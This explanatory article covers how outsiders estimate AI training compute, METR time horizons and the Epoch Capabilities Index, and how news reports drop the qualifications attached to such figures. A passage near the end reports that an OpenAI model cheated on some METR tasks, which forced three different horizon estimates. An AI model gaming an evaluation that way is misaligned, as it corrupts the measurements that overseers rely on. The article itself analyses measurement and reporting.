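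Some readers dropped this qualification within a day. backslashN wrote that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26, and a subheading in 机器之心 made the same change. This claim is stronger than Kaplan's and may be false. If Mythos Preview and the three Fable models all exceeded 10^26, Kaplan's sentence could still be true, but it would be hard to say that most of Anthropic's frontier models were below 10^26.

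Estimates also depend on what a model's total includes. backslashN reported that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, had confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning. But Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from a larger Mythos model. If so, a total for Opus 4.8 could be below 10^26 because it leaves out the larger model's compute.

### How badly the estimators did

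An estimate of 3 × 10^26 for a model that took 7 × 10^25 is wrong by a factor of about four. Epoch AI's labels allow for more than that whenever the main inputs are guesses, so an error of this size doesn't discredit estimates published with an honest range. But Kaplan said the estimates were typically too high. Random errors would have made about as many estimates too low as too high, so outsiders probably shared a mistaken assumption. The most likely one is that they underestimated how far Anthropic's methods had improved. It is unknown whether they made the same mistake about Google, OpenAI or xAI.

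Estimators can fairly object that Kaplan's statement gives no figure for any particular model, so nobody can use it to work out how wrong a given estimate was. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how developers allocate their compute, which would help. A total for each model, with a list of what it includes, would help more and leave outsiders much less to estimate.

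Rough estimates are also good enough for some purposes. Between the original transformer in 2017 and Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, training compute rose about five-million-fold, and an error of a factor of four hardly affects a trend of that size. Epoch AI still considers training compute a useful proxy for capability because the two have risen together. Its article with Google DeepMind's writers adds that the measure is practical because a developer roughly decides the amount before training, an auditor can check it afterwards, and it is comparable between companies.

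The same error matters a great deal for claims that a model is above or below a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's database as its main source, forecasts how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 operations each year to 2028. The forecast could be right about compute and still be a poor guide to the number of highly capable models if some of the best ones stay below 10^26. Legal thresholds based on compute have the same weakness.

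### Monitoring large clusters

Some proposals for international agreements on AI depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN thought Kaplan's statement seemed like "really bad news" for most of these proposals, and gave Plan A as an example. As backslashN describes it, Plan A would make algorithmic advances public because monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If training a frontier model takes less compute than Plan A assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another user concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

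Errors in these estimates matter when the people drafting an agreement decide how small a cluster monitors have to watch. They would not affect later measurements by monitors inside a data centre, who would not have to guess compute from prices or test scores. With the chip assumed above, a run of 10^26 operations takes 25,000 chips nearly four months. A run of 2 × 10^25, about what Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reported cost would buy, takes 5,000 chips the same time. Many more places could house 5,000 chips than 25,000, and the smaller cluster is easier to hide.

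Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He supposed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods have made training about three times as efficient. On those assumptions, a covert project would still need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. That is a reasonable defence of monitoring today, but each further gain in efficiency weakens it. An agreement would have to keep lowering the minimum cluster size it covers, and its drafters would need to know how fast efficiency was improving.

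Monitoring could also cover research. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that progress in AI software depends on computing power for experiments as well as on the people or AI systems that think of them, and that this favours rules restricting research compute. A developer trying to keep up with Anthropic's research would need a great deal of hardware, even if each of its training runs were small. But a covert project under Plan A could skip much of that research, because the results would be public. Kaplan's statement is therefore a bigger problem for agreements that make new algorithms public than for those that limit research.

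## Doubling times, indexes and conversions built on other estimates

Analysts also calculate numbers from figures that are already estimates. They fit doubling times to time horizons, combine benchmark scores into an index, and convert index scores into estimated time horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. Errors in the original figures carry over, and each calculation requires further choices.

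### How fast time horizons double

To get a doubling time, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. If horizons double every d days, they grow by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. The doubling time depends on where the line starts and which tasks METR used. In January 2026, when METR introduced the TH1.1 tasks, it published five rates. The last column below applies each rate to a horizon of five hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of 2025.

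| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year | Five hours, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original 170 tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 18 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 23 hours |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 (228 tasks) | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 35 hours |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10-fold | 51 hours |
| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold | 87 hours |

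The best-known doubling time, "about seven months", comes from METR's original paper (Kwa et al., 2025) and covers models released since 2019. When more models were added, the estimate became 196 days, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223. METR still described this as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The rounding alone lowers the implied yearly growth from 3.6-fold to 3.3-fold.

METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so a fair comparison of the two task sets has to start in 2023. The estimated doubling time since then is 131 days with the new tasks, down from 165 with the old ones, partly because METR's estimates for GPT-4 fell while those for recent models rose. The new figure is within the older estimate's interval (129 to 211 days), but METR points out that this is weak reassurance because the two sets share most of their tasks.

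The rates since 2024 are estimated from the fewest models, and METR gives no interval for either of them. The original paper suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time at that faster rate at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues gives about 3.6 months, which matches the 109 days in the table but comes from a different set of tasks.

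The periods that doubling times cover are easy to mix up. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for models from 2025 alone. METR's announcement gives 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024, but no rate for 2025 alone, so the post seems to have moved both periods forward by a year. The 10x a year in its title comes from 3.5 months, a value between its two doubling times. METR's doubling times are equivalent to 7-fold growth a year since 2023 and 17-fold since 2024.

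The January rates were also calculated before the March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. The correction has little effect on the growth rate, because a 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, and at 89 days per doubling, horizons double about eight times in two years.

The choice of success rate may matter more. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that Opus 4.6, which seemed to leap ahead on the 50% chart, was roughly on the existing trend at 80%. Growth also varies by kind of task. METR found doubling times of two to six months in software and reasoning tests, but Tesla's self-driving system improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, which is 1.5-fold growth.

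### From a doubling time to a forecast

Cotra's January forecast started from five hours for Opus 4.5 and a long-run rate of a little under two doublings a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress might have been faster, she raised her central guess to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Her range was sensible for someone unsure which window to trust, but the choice of window alone could put the estimate well outside it. The two fastest rates in the table would have given 51 and 87 hours.

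The error also grows with the length of the forecast. METR's interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. That means growth of between 5-fold and 11-fold over one year, and between 23-fold and 113-fold over two.

In a much more extreme case, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, starts with a horizon of 87 hours and doubles it every month, seven times, to reach the end of 2026. The result is 11,136 hours, or 278.4 working weeks. The analysis calls this result unlikely, but the digits are still meaningless. METR's interval for an early version of the model had an upper end of 55 hours. The same calculation gives about 180 hours if it starts from METR's estimate of 16 hours and doubles every two months.

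### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark covers the whole period from GPT-3.5 to today's models, because old tests are too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins many benchmarks into one scale using item-response theory, the method from educational testing that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. It treats each benchmark as a test with its own difficulty and assumes an S-shaped relationship:

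expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

Here A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, explains that a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test if other models' scores link their tests.

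Suppose s is 0.2 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 150. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, and one with an ability of 155 should score 73%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130, the same two models should score 98% and 99%, so that benchmark gives almost no evidence of which is better.

The formula depends only on differences between abilities and difficulties, so Epoch AI has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It does this by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no interval in a table of scores that Epoch AI calculated with its earlier method, but their abilities are still uncertain. Every other score is measured relative to them, so that uncertainty shows up in the other models' intervals.

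The table gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval of 151.54 to 158.38. The second decimal place is unnecessary when the interval is about seven points wide. GPT-5.2 is third, at 152.03, and the two models' intervals mostly overlap. The uncertainty is much larger for weaker models. GPT-4's interval is 18 points wide, and the interval for Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, runs from 33 to 100.

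A higher score is evidence that a model is more capable, at least at the kinds of work the benchmarks cover. Ratios between scores are meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary, so a score of 165 doesn't indicate 10% more capability than a score of 150.

Differences between scores are harder to interpret. Within the formula, five extra points always multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, and that claims about big leaps or exponential progress need such units. This is a serious problem for Epoch AI's own finding that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. If points near the top of the scale represent smaller improvements than points lower down, some of that acceleration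 comes from the scale.

Epoch AI calls its result consistent with METR's time horizons, whose growth also sped up in 2024. The comparison supports the direction of the change but not its size, because growth in the index sped up by 90% in April and growth in the horizons by 40% in October.

### The November 2026 revision

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group moved the index to a Bayesian model on 4 November. Álvarez and Barry (2026) write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change provides better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

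A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown and uses the data to work out how probable each combination of values is. If the model's assumptions are right, its 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, which is what people wrongly take a confidence interval to mean. An analyst can also easily find the probability that one AI model is ahead of another by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations in which it is ahead. Two overlapping intervals, such as those for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, don't provide that probability.

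The new intervals still depend on the assumptions. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified one such assumption within two weeks. The S-shaped curve never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability, and the analyst must replace it with a slightly lower score. In the example above, recording a perfect score on the benchmark with a difficulty of 130 as 99% implies an ability of 153, while recording it as 99.9% implies about 165. A model's other scores would pull these estimates closer together, so the effect on the real index should be smaller. But it will matter more as models reach 100% on more tests.

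A week after the revision, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. Calculating its lead over Gemini 3 Pro requires both models' scores from the revised index, because Gemini 3 Pro's 153.99 predates the revision.

### Similar loss, different index scores

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from both internal and public benchmarks. Kaplan used it to argue that pretraining loss alone is a poor basis for a limit on AI development, since it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table combines his figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with Epoch AI's earlier scores for the same models.

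| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 (129–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 (138–143) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

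From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed while Anthropic's index rose 22 points, more than the distance between the two models whose scores Epoch AI fixes. That rise is much too large to be noise in the index. The two indexes differ by no more than about two points on any model, although they probably share many benchmarks and so could have the same errors.

The loss values of Claude and GPT models can't be compared. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

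*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This headline ratio is large partly because the earlier rate is so small. If the true earlier rate were 0.03 a year, the ratio would be about five.

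The early period was also slow only by this measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. He thinks the recent acceleration is probably real, but notes that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. "Seven times faster" therefore describes one stage of training at one company, not the change in the pace of AI progress as a whole.

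### Turning index scores into hours

METR can't test every model. After its May 2026 update, its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. Benchmark scores are usually available sooner, so some analysts estimate the missing horizons from the ECI. They fit a line relating the index to the logarithm of the horizon for models that have both, then use it to estimate the horizon in hours for a model that has only an index score.

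The published figures are enough for a rough conversion from ECI score to time horizon. GPT-4 has an older ECI score of 126 and a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on TH1.1, while GPT-5 has a score of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes, so the horizon doubles about every four points. Claude Opus 4.5 has almost the same ECI score as GPT-5, but its horizon is 320 minutes, about 50% longer. A reasonable estimate for a model scoring 150 is about 4.4 hours, which is between the two.

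A model that scored 160 would then be two and a half doublings higher, at about 25 hours. Several errors have entered this figure:

- If the index score could be wrong by three points either way, the horizon could be anything from 15 to 42 hours.
- The horizons behind the line are uncertain by roughly a factor of two in each direction. METR tested all the models on the same tasks, so the errors are related, and adding more models to the line won't average them out. If these errors are independent of the error in the index, the combined range is about 10 to 60 hours.
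- The slope depends on which models the analyst includes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 alone give 4.6 points per doubling, which lowers the central estimate to 20 hours.

The estimate is also above 16 hours, where METR considers its own TH1.1 measurements unreliable. Nobody had measured whether the line stayed straight beyond that point. Such a conversion can support an estimate no more precise than "about a day, and possibly less than half or more than twice that."

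### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam used horizons converted this way in his comparison with the companies' internal work. His ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google at 80% success, compare estimates for the same models.

He also gives much larger ratios, 133 and 177, for the most capable model available on 1 September, with a converted horizon of 26.7 hours. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The smaller ratios are fairer because the larger ones may compare one company's best model with another company's internal results. The 26.7-hour figure is also a long extrapolation. With a slope like that of Opus 4.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of about 270 hours, but the longest task in TH1.1 takes 30 hours.

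Even the matched figures measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while work inside a company is often unclear and depends on knowledge of the project. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A 33-fold gap is about one and a half orders of magnitude, so Naam's result is compatible with METR's account of its chart.

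The human times probably differ as well. METR's times are for people new to a project. If a company measures tasks by how long its own experienced staff would take, the same work counts as a shorter task, so the internal horizon is shorter even if the model does equally well.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections: that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead, and that some of the internal tasks might be impossible. A lead for Anthropic could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, but not the 33 and 41. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal for all of them. If a share q of tasks is impossible for any model, the success curve becomes:

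chance of success = (1 − q) / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The curve for Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon (h) of 12 hours and β at 0.6, gives an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to 7 minutes, while the 50% horizon falls only to 6.6 hours. An 80% horizon for real work may therefore depend as much on missing files and unclear requests as on the length of task a model can handle. METR tries to remove such tasks, and dropped 15 confusing or faulty ones when it made TH1.1. But a manager deciding what to delegate has to deal with them, so the internal figure is much more useful for that decision than the converted one.

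Naam's evidence about growth is harder to dismiss. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. With a constant share of impossible tasks, the 80% horizon in the formula above is a fixed fraction of h, so the internal horizon would be shorter but would grow at the same rate. The share might have risen, though, if staff gave the models more ambitious work as the models improved. The trend also covers only four months at one company, a shorter period than those behind METR's fastest doubling times.

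## How figures lose their qualifications in the media

METR publishes its time horizons with a definition, an interval and a list of warnings. Many people instead see the number in a headline, a screenshot or someone else's summary, where a few changed words can turn a cautious estimate into a claim that METR never made. Two older figures, GPT-4's bar exam result and the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, lost their qualifications in similar ways.

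### The misreadings that METR has tried to correct

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, published a list of common misreadings through METR. The first was mistaking human working time for the AI's, and the second was treating the numbers as precise. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote, "we mean those error bars".

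He also warned managers against assuming that a model with a ten-hour horizon can take over every task shorter than ten hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work a company can automate. A better model may need help half as often, but its mistakes will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

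Other qualifications concerned the kind of task. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, a task's length does not always predict its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a test made from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly reflect the hours involved, and Kwa did not know why it failed to predict success.

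He was most doubtful about horizons of months or years. A three-year horizon might mean that a model could replace an employee who gets normal feedback from a manager, or that it could do a three-year project alone. METR had no tasks that involved back-and-forth with a person, so its data couldn't be used to decide between the two meanings. Forecasts at that range are just as fragile. In one well-known forecasting model, changing a single assumption about how fast the growth accelerates moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

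In a February article for *MIT Technology Review*, Grace Huckins called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Sydney Von Arx of METR told her that "people are reading too much into the graph", which the journalist Derek Thompson quotes in his own account of "several major misunderstandings". The magazine published a second article about the chart in November. According to Newsroom America's summary of that article, people often misinterpreted the original plot because its measures are complex, and the main open question is how far progress on tasks that can be checked automatically carries over to other work.

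Critics had noticed the problem earlier. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus credited METR with limiting its finding to software tasks and blamed social media posts for extending it to tasks in general. He had seen no post that considered that the result might not apply to other kinds of tasks.

### From "half the time" to "reliably"

When METR introduced time horizons, it used the word "reliably" to describe a limit on what models could do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explained that the best models could do some tasks that take experts hours, but "can only reliably complete tasks of up to a few minutes long". METR gave this as the reason that models with superhuman test scores were not yet much help in people's daily work.

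A year later, the word "reliably" was being applied to the headline number. Griffin (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 gets closer to automating an entire day*, wrote that the model "can reliably complete" tasks that would take an expert nearly 15 hours. AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* contains a nearly identical statement, so one was copied from the other or both were copied from a third text. Both articles then correctly define the horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds about half the time. The *AI Newspaper Today* piece even discusses the February article about misreadings.

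A model that fails half the time isn't reliable in any ordinary sense. Opus 4.6's time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 70 minutes.

Other writers kept the 50% success rate but changed the meaning of the hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026) appeared on 20 February, the day METR released its estimate. It credits an X account called God of Prompt, "citing METR Evals". The headline reads "14.5 Hours Autonomous Coding at 50% Success". The body also gives the interval, but "autonomous coding" in the headline makes the hours sound like the AI's working time.

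MindStudio's *Claude Opus 4.6 Runs Autonomous Tasks for 14.5 Hours at 50% Completion* takes this misreading furthest. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, describes the number as a measure of "how long a model can run unsupervised" before failing half its tasks. It also attributes the number to "Anthropic's meter evaluation", although METR is an outside tester. The spelling "meter" and a benchmark called "GDP-valve" (probably OpenAI's GDPval) suggest that someone wrote the article from an automatic transcript of speech.

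The article then bases practical advice on the error, telling readers to save the model's progress during a 14-hour run, budget for the tokens and try a 30-minute version first. Much of that is sensible for any long job, but METR's number is no reason to expect a 14-hour run, since AI agents usually work much faster than people. MindStudio also claims that no competing model has a comparable figure, although METR added figures for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day.

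These small sites show how a figure can change but don't establish how often this happens. The misreading about working time also appears on more careful pages. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page with some of the most careful numbers on the subject, opens by defining METR's measure as "how long an AI system can work independently". SmarterX's *AI Just Crossed a Major Threshold for Autonomous Work (And It's Accelerating)* starts from the same idea, but then correctly describes the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 as human work.

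### An interval can survive and still mislead

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 came with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, which describes the uncertainty of the estimate. Several articles repeated the interval but explained it wrongly. Aigazine wrote that the range "captures just how variable sustained AI work can be", as if the model's endurance changed from one task to the next.

The newsletter Natural 20 presented the upper end as a second achievement, pointing out that 98 hours is "more than two full work weeks". It could equally have pointed out that the lower end, six hours, is less than one working day. Griffin quoted both ends and METR's warning that the tasks were nearly saturated, then concluded that the test "may be underselling the model's true capability". That was possible, but METR's correction, less than two weeks after its first estimate, lowered the estimate.

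Readers may be better off seeing "somewhere between one and twelve working days", which has no point estimate, than "14.5 hours (6 to 98)" with any of these explanations.

### Which copies still give 14.5 hours

In articles published on 2 April 2026, a month after METR lowered its estimate to about 12 hours, Lee reported 12 hours and the corrected interval, while Griffin reported 14.5 hours and the old interval.

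| Source | Date of the copy | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | April 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Aigazine | May 2026 | 14.5 hours | 6–98 hours |
| Metavert | October 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| MindStudio | November 2026 | 14.5 hours | none |
| Griffin | November 2026 | 14.5 hours | 6–98 hours |

Griffin's page was already a month out of date when it appeared. MindStudio's article must also postdate the correction, because it discusses Claude Opus 4.7, a later model. Neither mentions that METR had changed the figure. Metavert gives both numbers, the date of the correction and the reason for it. Its interval is slightly narrower than the one Cotra gave in March, because it comes from the October version of METR's data file.

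Using the old figure is the least harmful of these errors, because the difference between 14.5 and 12 hours is small compared with either interval. But an outdated number is easy to check, and its use shows that nobody went back to the source.

Old and new figures can also end up side by side. In one passage, AI Directory reports that some models can complete computing tasks that take an expert more than 14 hours, and that "current models" succeed about half the time on tasks of about one hour. Both figures come from METR, but the second described the best models of early 2025.

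### Extra digits for Claude Mythos Preview

METR gave a deliberately vague estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* kept the "at least" and the interval, and put the difficulty of measurement in the headline. It also said that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and quoted METR's warning that results in this range are "unstable and less meaningful".

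Metavert took these details from The Decoder and preserved them, so details can survive being copied more than once. Its table, however, lists the same model at about 17.4 hours. Another third-party table gives the same estimate as 1044.78 minutes. The last digit of that figure represents about half a second, while the interval is more than 46 hours wide.

METR seems to have supplied the digits in Metavert's figure of 17.4 hours, which comes from the data file behind METR's results page. METR put the words "at least" only in the text that people read, so a program that collects numbers from the file gets the estimate without them. The resulting table looks more exact than METR's own announcement.

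METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was harder to report without its qualifications. The model had cheated on some tasks, so METR calculated its time horizon in three ways. Counting the cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours, excluding those runs gave about 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR would not call any of the three robust. A writer who wanted one number for a headline would have had to choose how to count the cheating. Metavert reports all three figures and METR's disclaimer.

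### What larger news outlets kept

A Sky News report from late February, republished by the local radio station Coast FM as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), said that AI "is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled, which is a much narrower claim, because handling tasks twice as long doesn't make a system twice as good.

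The rest of the report is better than that sentence. It explains that a 50% success rate means models "fail as often as they succeed", and that a business run that way wouldn't last long. It quotes Joel Becker of METR saying the group was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements, and warns that small changes to the tests might have changed the result. It leaves out the 14.5-hour figure, so readers learned how uncertain the estimate was and had no number to misremember.

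Lee's article, by contrast, gave the interval and quoted METR's David Rein, who wrote that when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it". But its opening list of models described the tasks that each "could complete" without giving a success rate. Lee also divided GPT-5's three hours by GPT-2's two seconds and called the longer tasks 5,400 times "harder" (his quotation marks). That ratio is fair for human working times, but nobody has shown that difficulty grows in proportion.

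In an earlier article on Opus 4.5, The Decoder kept the 80% horizon of 27 minutes, an unusually useful detail, but wrongly reported that METR's test "only covers 14 samples". The whole test had about 170 tasks at the time. The 14 probably comes from a critique The Decoder linked to, in which Shashwat Goel counted the tasks lasting between one and four hours. Caveats can lose their qualifications too, and this one made the evidence look weaker than it was.

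METR's November update led to a new headline number within two days. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site *The Information* as saying that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He doesn't give a success rate, but he does report that most human times for the new tasks are estimates and that METR had few tasks requiring judgement.

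In the same article, Faisal gives Naam's results for real work at Google and then at OpenAI, followed by the ratios "33 and 41". A reader would naturally take 33 as Google's ratio, but Naam reported 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Faisal and Newsroom America also attribute a doubling time of four months to METR's original chart, although the original estimate was about seven months.

### GPT-4 and the top 10% on the bar exam

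When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, well above the pass mark in every state that uses it.

A score becomes a percentile only when someone chooses a group to compare it with. Eric Martínez, then at MIT, examined that choice in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The exam takes place in February and July. Most people sit it for the first time in July, so the February group contains many who have already failed. Martínez found that 298 comes out near the 90th percentile in approximate conversions from February sittings in Illinois. Against other groups, the same score looks much less impressive:

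| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | |
| July test takers in Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The lower percentiles are also estimates, because the exam's organisers don't publish full tables and Martínez had to assume how scores were distributed among first-time test takers and people who passed. He also questioned the score of 298. He could reproduce GPT-4's result on the multiple-choice half, but found that the people who graded its essays had not followed the official procedure. None of this shows that GPT-4 failed the exam. Its result was remarkable for 2023, and saying that it passed, unlike giving a percentile, doesn't require a comparison group.

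"Top 10%" did need a comparison group, which OpenAI's announcement identified only as "test takers". *Forbes* then ran the headline "GPT-4 Beats 90% Of Lawyers Trying To Pass The Bar", which left out "simulated" and "around" and replaced "test takers" with "lawyers". In the last row of the table, which comes closest to a comparison with lawyers, GPT-4 was about average overall and near the bottom on essays, the part of the exam that most resembles legal work.

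Unlike METR's figures, OpenAI's percentile was already misleading when OpenAI published it, because it depended on an unusually weak comparison group. Even a reporter who copied OpenAI's sentence exactly would have misled readers.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model in December 2024. The technical report gives both the arithmetic behind the cost and its limits. Training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Pretraining accounted for 2.664 million of those, teaching the model to handle longer texts for 119,000, and post-training for 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

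2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The report adds that this figure covers only the "official training" of V3, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation experiment removes part of a design to see how much it contributed.) The dollar figure is also less certain than the count of chip-hours, because it assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour. At $1 or $4, the same training would have cost $2.8 million or $11.2 million.

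The number became widely known a month later, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer expensive chips. Reuters reported the essentials, that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million on training V3. CNN wrote that DeepSeek had spent $5.6 million "powering its base AI model", and compared this with the hundreds of millions or billions that US companies spend on AI. The $5.6 million is the assumed cost of renting chips for one successful training run, whereas the US spending includes research, failed experiments, staff and buildings.

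President Trump drew the same contrast that day. He told Republican members of Congress that a cheaper method was good news because companies would spend less "instead of spending billions and billions." He didn't cite the $5.6 million figure, which by then was no longer necessary to make the comparison.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fairer comparison in an essay that month. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, which makes the gap several-fold instead of a hundredfold or more. As a competitor who wanted tighter controls on chip exports, he had an interest in the argument, but he was comparing one training run with another. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. That is consistent with the $5.576 million figure, which covers only one training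 run.

The pattern repeated in September 2025, when DeepSeek published the cost of R1's additional training in the journal *Nature*. Reuters reported in a headline that the model had "cost just $294,000 to train". That sum paid for the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Including V3's training, the total is about $5.9 million, 20 times as much.

DeepSeek had stated the exclusion clearly, right after the total, but media reports that quoted the total rarely mentioned it.

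### Headlines and screenshots

Lack of space explains some of these losses. A headline has room for "14.5 hours" and perhaps "50%", but not for the kind of task, the comparison group or the interval. Lack of space doesn't explain why "reliably", "autonomous" and "lawyers" were added, since the sentences would have been shorter and more accurate without them.

Charts have a similar problem. Lee found the interval for Opus 4.6 by moving his cursor over its dot on METR's page. A screenshot of the chart keeps the dot and the steep line, which is probably the part people want to share, but loses the interval because it appears only under the cursor.

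In August 2026, Elon Musk posted an extreme example, a chart with no vertical axis whose blue bars grew taller from July 2023 to July 2026 under the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, couldn't tell whether the bars stood for spending, data centres or a benchmark, and Musk's own chatbot produced only a guess at the meaning of a joke written on the chart. The chart still conveyed that something was growing fast, and that may be all many people take from METR's chart too.

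### Copies that cite copies

Scientists also drop qualifications when they cite research. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the belief that a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease also damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations between them that concerned the belief. Of the ten papers that contained the main original data, four supported the belief and six weakened it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to those data.

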